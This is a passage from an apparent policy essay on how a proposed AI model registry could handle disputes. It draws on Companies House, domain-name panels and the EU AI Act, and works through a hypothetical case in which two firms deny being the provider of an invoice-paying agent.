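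### False entries at Companies House

Disputes at Companies House, the British registrar, often involve people who never agreed to be on its register. A fraudster might register a company at a stranger's home, or name the stranger as a director.

Companies House removes information if it is satisfied that a document is false or misleading, that somebody sent it without the company's authority, or that it records a transaction that never happened. Applicants have to supply details and as much supporting evidence as they can. Since 4 March 2024, people outside the company have also been able to apply for removal, according to Gateley's *The role and powers of the registrar*.

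The registrar can add a note to an entry instead of deleting it, and can demand more information from the company. Ignoring the demand is an offence. If a company uses an address without permission, the registrar can replace it with a default address. Harper James' *Companies House steps up ECCTA enforcement* reports that the registrar has done this to more than 82,000 companies, which risk removal from the register if they don't supply a proper address.

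A company with a misleading name gets 28 days to change it. If it doesn't, the registrar can replace the name with the company's number, according to Company Record's *Two Years of ECCTA Name-Change Directions*. An AI register could use the same sanction, replacing a misleading name with the code that every entry already has.

The registrar can use these powers to fight organised fraud as well as to handle individual complaints. In 2024, criminals registered copies of well-known restaurant companies, often changing only one character or punctuation mark in the name. Companies House's *Our new powers in action* (2025) says such groups typically aim to open bank accounts or order goods in the real company's name. The registrar removed 965 companies and 2,895 fraudulent appointments, according to Companies House's *Then and now* (2025).

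Removal can still be slow. The law firm Browne Jacobson describes a case in which Companies House took up to six weeks to remove a false address and the director's details, and three months to dissolve the company. An agent posing as a bank could cheat thousands of people in that time. An AI registry should be able to put a warning on an entry within hours, before it investigates.

The British and international systems also suggest roughly how many staff a registry will need. Panellists at WIPO and its largest competitor decided 8,236 domain cases in 2025, out of roughly 380 million registered domains. Companies House has removed 151,000 misused addresses since March 2024, from a register of roughly 5.3 million entries. At these rates, a register of 100,000 agent operators would have about two name disputes a year and nearly 3,000 bad addresses to correct over a couple of years. Most of the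 staff should therefore be clerks who check evidence of identity, with a few outside panellists on call.

### Whether two entries describe the same model

Matching hashes settle this question at once, but different hashes leave it open.

A 2024 case shows what other evidence can help. A small team that included Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V, and Chinese developers accused the team of copying their MiniCPM model. Llama3-V could read characters from ancient bamboo strips, using data that the Chinese developers had scanned and labelled themselves and never published. It also made mistakes similar to MiniCPM's. Two of Llama3-V's makers apologised and withdrew it.

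Other accusations are harder to settle. In 2025, an anonymous group argued that statistical patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model showed that it came from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it. The weights were public, but only Huawei had the training records that might have settled the question.

A registry could ask the complainant for initial evidence, such as shared rare errors or unusually similar weights. If the evidence is good enough, the registrant would have to open its weights and training records to an independent laboratory. The laboratory would report only whether one model came from the other, so neither company would see its rival's secrets. If one did, the registry would fill in the parent field and keep both codes, because customers may have stored either one.

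### Contesting an EU classification

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model should not count as a systemic risk. Under Article 52, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, the provider must send its arguments when it notifies that the model has reached the threshold. The provider has to prove its case, and exceptions are meant to be rare.

The Act presumes that a model above the threshold matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A provider whose model passes the threshold but performs much worse than the leading ones could submit benchmark results to rebut this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider's duties end when the Commission tells it that it accepts the arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A provider that postpones its safety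 work until it gets an answer could therefore be in breach for the whole waiting period, and Article 52 sets the Commission no deadline for answering.

If the Commission has designated a model below the threshold, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market, so if the Commission designated a model partly because it had 12,000, a fall to 4,000 would be a new reason.

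This right to reassessment covers only models that the Commission has designated. A provider whose model passed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 has no equivalent right to show in 2028 that the model is now far behind the frontier. The Commission could raise the threshold for everyone, but a yearly review on request would be simpler and would take outdated models off the list.

Article 80 covers disputes in the other direction, when an authority suspects that a provider has wrongly claimed an exemption from the rules for high-risk uses. Here the authority has to make the case:

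1. It needs sufficient reason to doubt the exemption before it evaluates the system.
2. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it sets a deadline for the provider to comply with the rules.
3. If the provider doesn't comply, it can be fined, and the authority must restrict or withdraw the system in its own country.
4. Other EU countries and the Commission have three months to object to the restriction. If one does, the Commission decides within six months of hearing about the restriction whether it was justified.

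Suppose a provider registers a CV-formatting tool as exempt, and a rejected applicant discovers that the tool also ranks applicants. Anyone can complain to the national authority under Article 85, so the applicant doesn't have to be a customer. The provider faces a fine if it misclassified the tool to avoid the rules, even if it corrects the entry as soon as the authority asks.

When the same company built both an AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, the EU's AI Office usually takes over from the national authority. The national authority can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will.

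The EU has little experience with any of this. The duties for high-risk uses haven't started yet, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers only on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Rules for an AI register

A registry could combine parts of these procedures, with different rules for each kind of dispute:

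| Dispute | Who may complain | Who must prove the case | What the entry shows meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it be registered? | The registrant, or anyone with evidence of a wrong exemption | The registrant if it is above the threshold, otherwise the authority | Registered, with a note that the registrant objects |
| Who is responsible? | Either company, the operator, or anyone harmed | A company that denies responsibility | Both companies as contacts |
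| Same model? | Any registrant or researcher | The complainant at first, then the registrant | Both entries, linked to each other |
| Who may use the name? | Anyone whose name it imitates | The complainant | The name, with a warning if people could lose money |
| False or impersonating? | The person named, or anyone with evidence | The registrant, once the complainant has proved their identity | A warning, with any private address hidden |

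Buyers' software should not reject a model just because its entry is marked as disputed. Otherwise a company could take a rival's model off the market for weeks by filing a complaint. Only an emergency suspension should trigger a rejection, and a senior official should have to sign the suspension and review it within a few days.

**Time limits.** Thirty days to submit documents seems to work in the music business, and companies should be able to find a contract in that time. The registry also needs a deadline for its decision, since the Collective's disputes can continue indefinitely and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission. Fourteen days, the limit for domain panellists, would be enough in simple cases, but a laboratory comparing two models may need two months.

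**Abusive claims.** A UDRP panellist can declare that a complainant attempted reverse domain name hijacking (trying to take a domain from its rightful holder) but can't impose a fine. The EU can fine companies up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving an authority misleading information, but only if the authority requested it, so an unprompted false complaint might go unpunished. An AI registry could require companies to deposit perhaps €1,000 with each claim and keep the money if the claim is abusive. Reporting the misuse of one's own name or address should be free.

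**Confidential evidence.** The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has a useful rule for cases that may end in a fine. The provider normally gets edited copies of the documents. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can see the originals but may not show them to the provider. The provider has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. If another company's complaint started the case, the Commission must hear that company before dropping the case.

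**Appeals.** Somebody who did not work on the case should review a disputed decision first, because going to court is slow and expensive. The company should then be able to go to court. Companies generally have two months to challenge a European Commission decision in the EU's courts. The decision stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it, and the same rule for registries would stop registrants from using appeals to keep false entries in place.

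### Correcting the record without deciding who pays

A registry can decide who should appear in an entry, but courts should decide who owns a model or has to pay for the damage it caused. These questions need different evidence. A clerk can tell from a release log which company put a model into use, but deciding who pays may require witnesses, experts and a judgment about who was careless.

The separation is harder in practice because people rely on entries before any court has ruled. The Collective faced this problem when songwriters took back rights they had sold decades earlier, as US law often allows, and it had to decide whom to pay. Its policy would have let the former publishers keep collecting royalties in many cases. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) found that the policy rested on a legal error and conflicted with its earlier guidance. It issued a rule that established whom to pay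 and corrected for royalties that had gone to the wrong owner.

A registry's default rules can therefore affect who pays, even if the registry never judges a dispute. The registry should publish these rules, and a court or ministry should be able to overrule them. The law should also state that an entry is evidence of who the provider is but doesn't prove fault. Otherwise, companies would fight every entry as if it were a lawsuit.

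### Two firms that both deny being the provider

Ledgerline, a hypothetical software company, sells an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The agent runs on a version of the Heron model that another company, Tarn, fine-tuned following Ledgerline's instructions. One importer's copy of the agent pays €180,000 to a fraudster who sent forged invoices. Tarn says it only did a training job for a customer. Ledgerline says it bought a finished model and doesn't know how it works.

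The EU's compute test would not make either firm the provider of a new general-purpose model. Heron has 70 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 1.5×10¹³ tokens, which took about 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines set the limit at a third of the original compute, or 2.1×10²⁴ FLOP. Tarn trained on 2×10⁹ tokens, which took 8.4×10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/2,500 of the limit.

The result would be the same if nobody knew Heron's training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines then use a fixed figure instead. For a model without systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP, still about 40 times what Tarn used. Heron's developer would remain the model's provider, although it didn't choose the invoices or release the new version.

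Ledgerline would be the provider of the agent as an AI system, because it sells the agent under its own name. But paying invoices isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so Ledgerline would not have to register the agent. The importer would find neither company in the EU database.

Suppose instead that the importer's country has a register in which every fine-tuned model has its own entry. By law, the provider is the company that puts a version into use under its own name, unless it proves that another company controlled the release. The case might go like this:

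| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The importer complains and gives the agent's instance number. The hosting company's log shows that the agent was running build 3 of Tarn's version |
| 2 | The registry lists both companies as contacts, notes that they dispute who is the provider, and orders both to keep their records |
| 3 | It asks both who chose the training data, who tested build 3 and who put it into use. They have 30 days to reply |
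| 33 | Tarn sends the contract and a record showing that it handed over the weights in January. Ledgerline's own release log shows that its engineer switched on build 3 on 12 February |
| 47 | A case officer names Ledgerline as provider and records Tarn as the company that trained the model |
| 60 | Ledgerline appeals, eight days before the 21-day deadline |
| 90 | A reviewer upholds the decision for build 3 but finds that Tarn ran builds 1 and 2 during a trial. The entry now names Tarn as provider until 11 February |

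Ledgerline can now appeal to a court, which would review whether the registry applied the rule correctly and treated both companies fairly. Ledgerline's name stays in the entry, with a note about the appeal, unless the court orders otherwise.

The importer doesn't have to wait for any of this before suing for its €180,000. A judge might find that Ledgerline failed to test the agent properly, that the agent learned from Tarn's training data to skip a check on bank account numbers, and that the importer ignored a warning. If the judge put 50% of the blame on Ledgerline, 30% on Tarn and 20% on the importer, Ledgerline would pay €90,000 and Tarn €54,000, and the importer would bear the remaining €36,000. The register would still list Ledgerline as the only provider of build 3. But if new evidence at trial showed that Tarn had secretly controlled the release, the registry should reopen the case.

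The registry could have answered the complaint much faster if it had already held these facts:

- the code and build of the model behind Ledgerline's agent, with the dates when each build went into use;
- the hash of each build and its parent, Heron;
- who trained each build, who holds the weights and who can release or withdraw it;
- the importer's entry as operator, and the name of the hosting company that keeps the log;
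- a confirmation from each company that it accepts the role the entry gives it.

The confirmation would probably save the most time. If Tarn had named Ledgerline as provider in January and Ledgerline had been given 14 days to accept or object, the two companies would have argued about this before the agent paid its first invoice.
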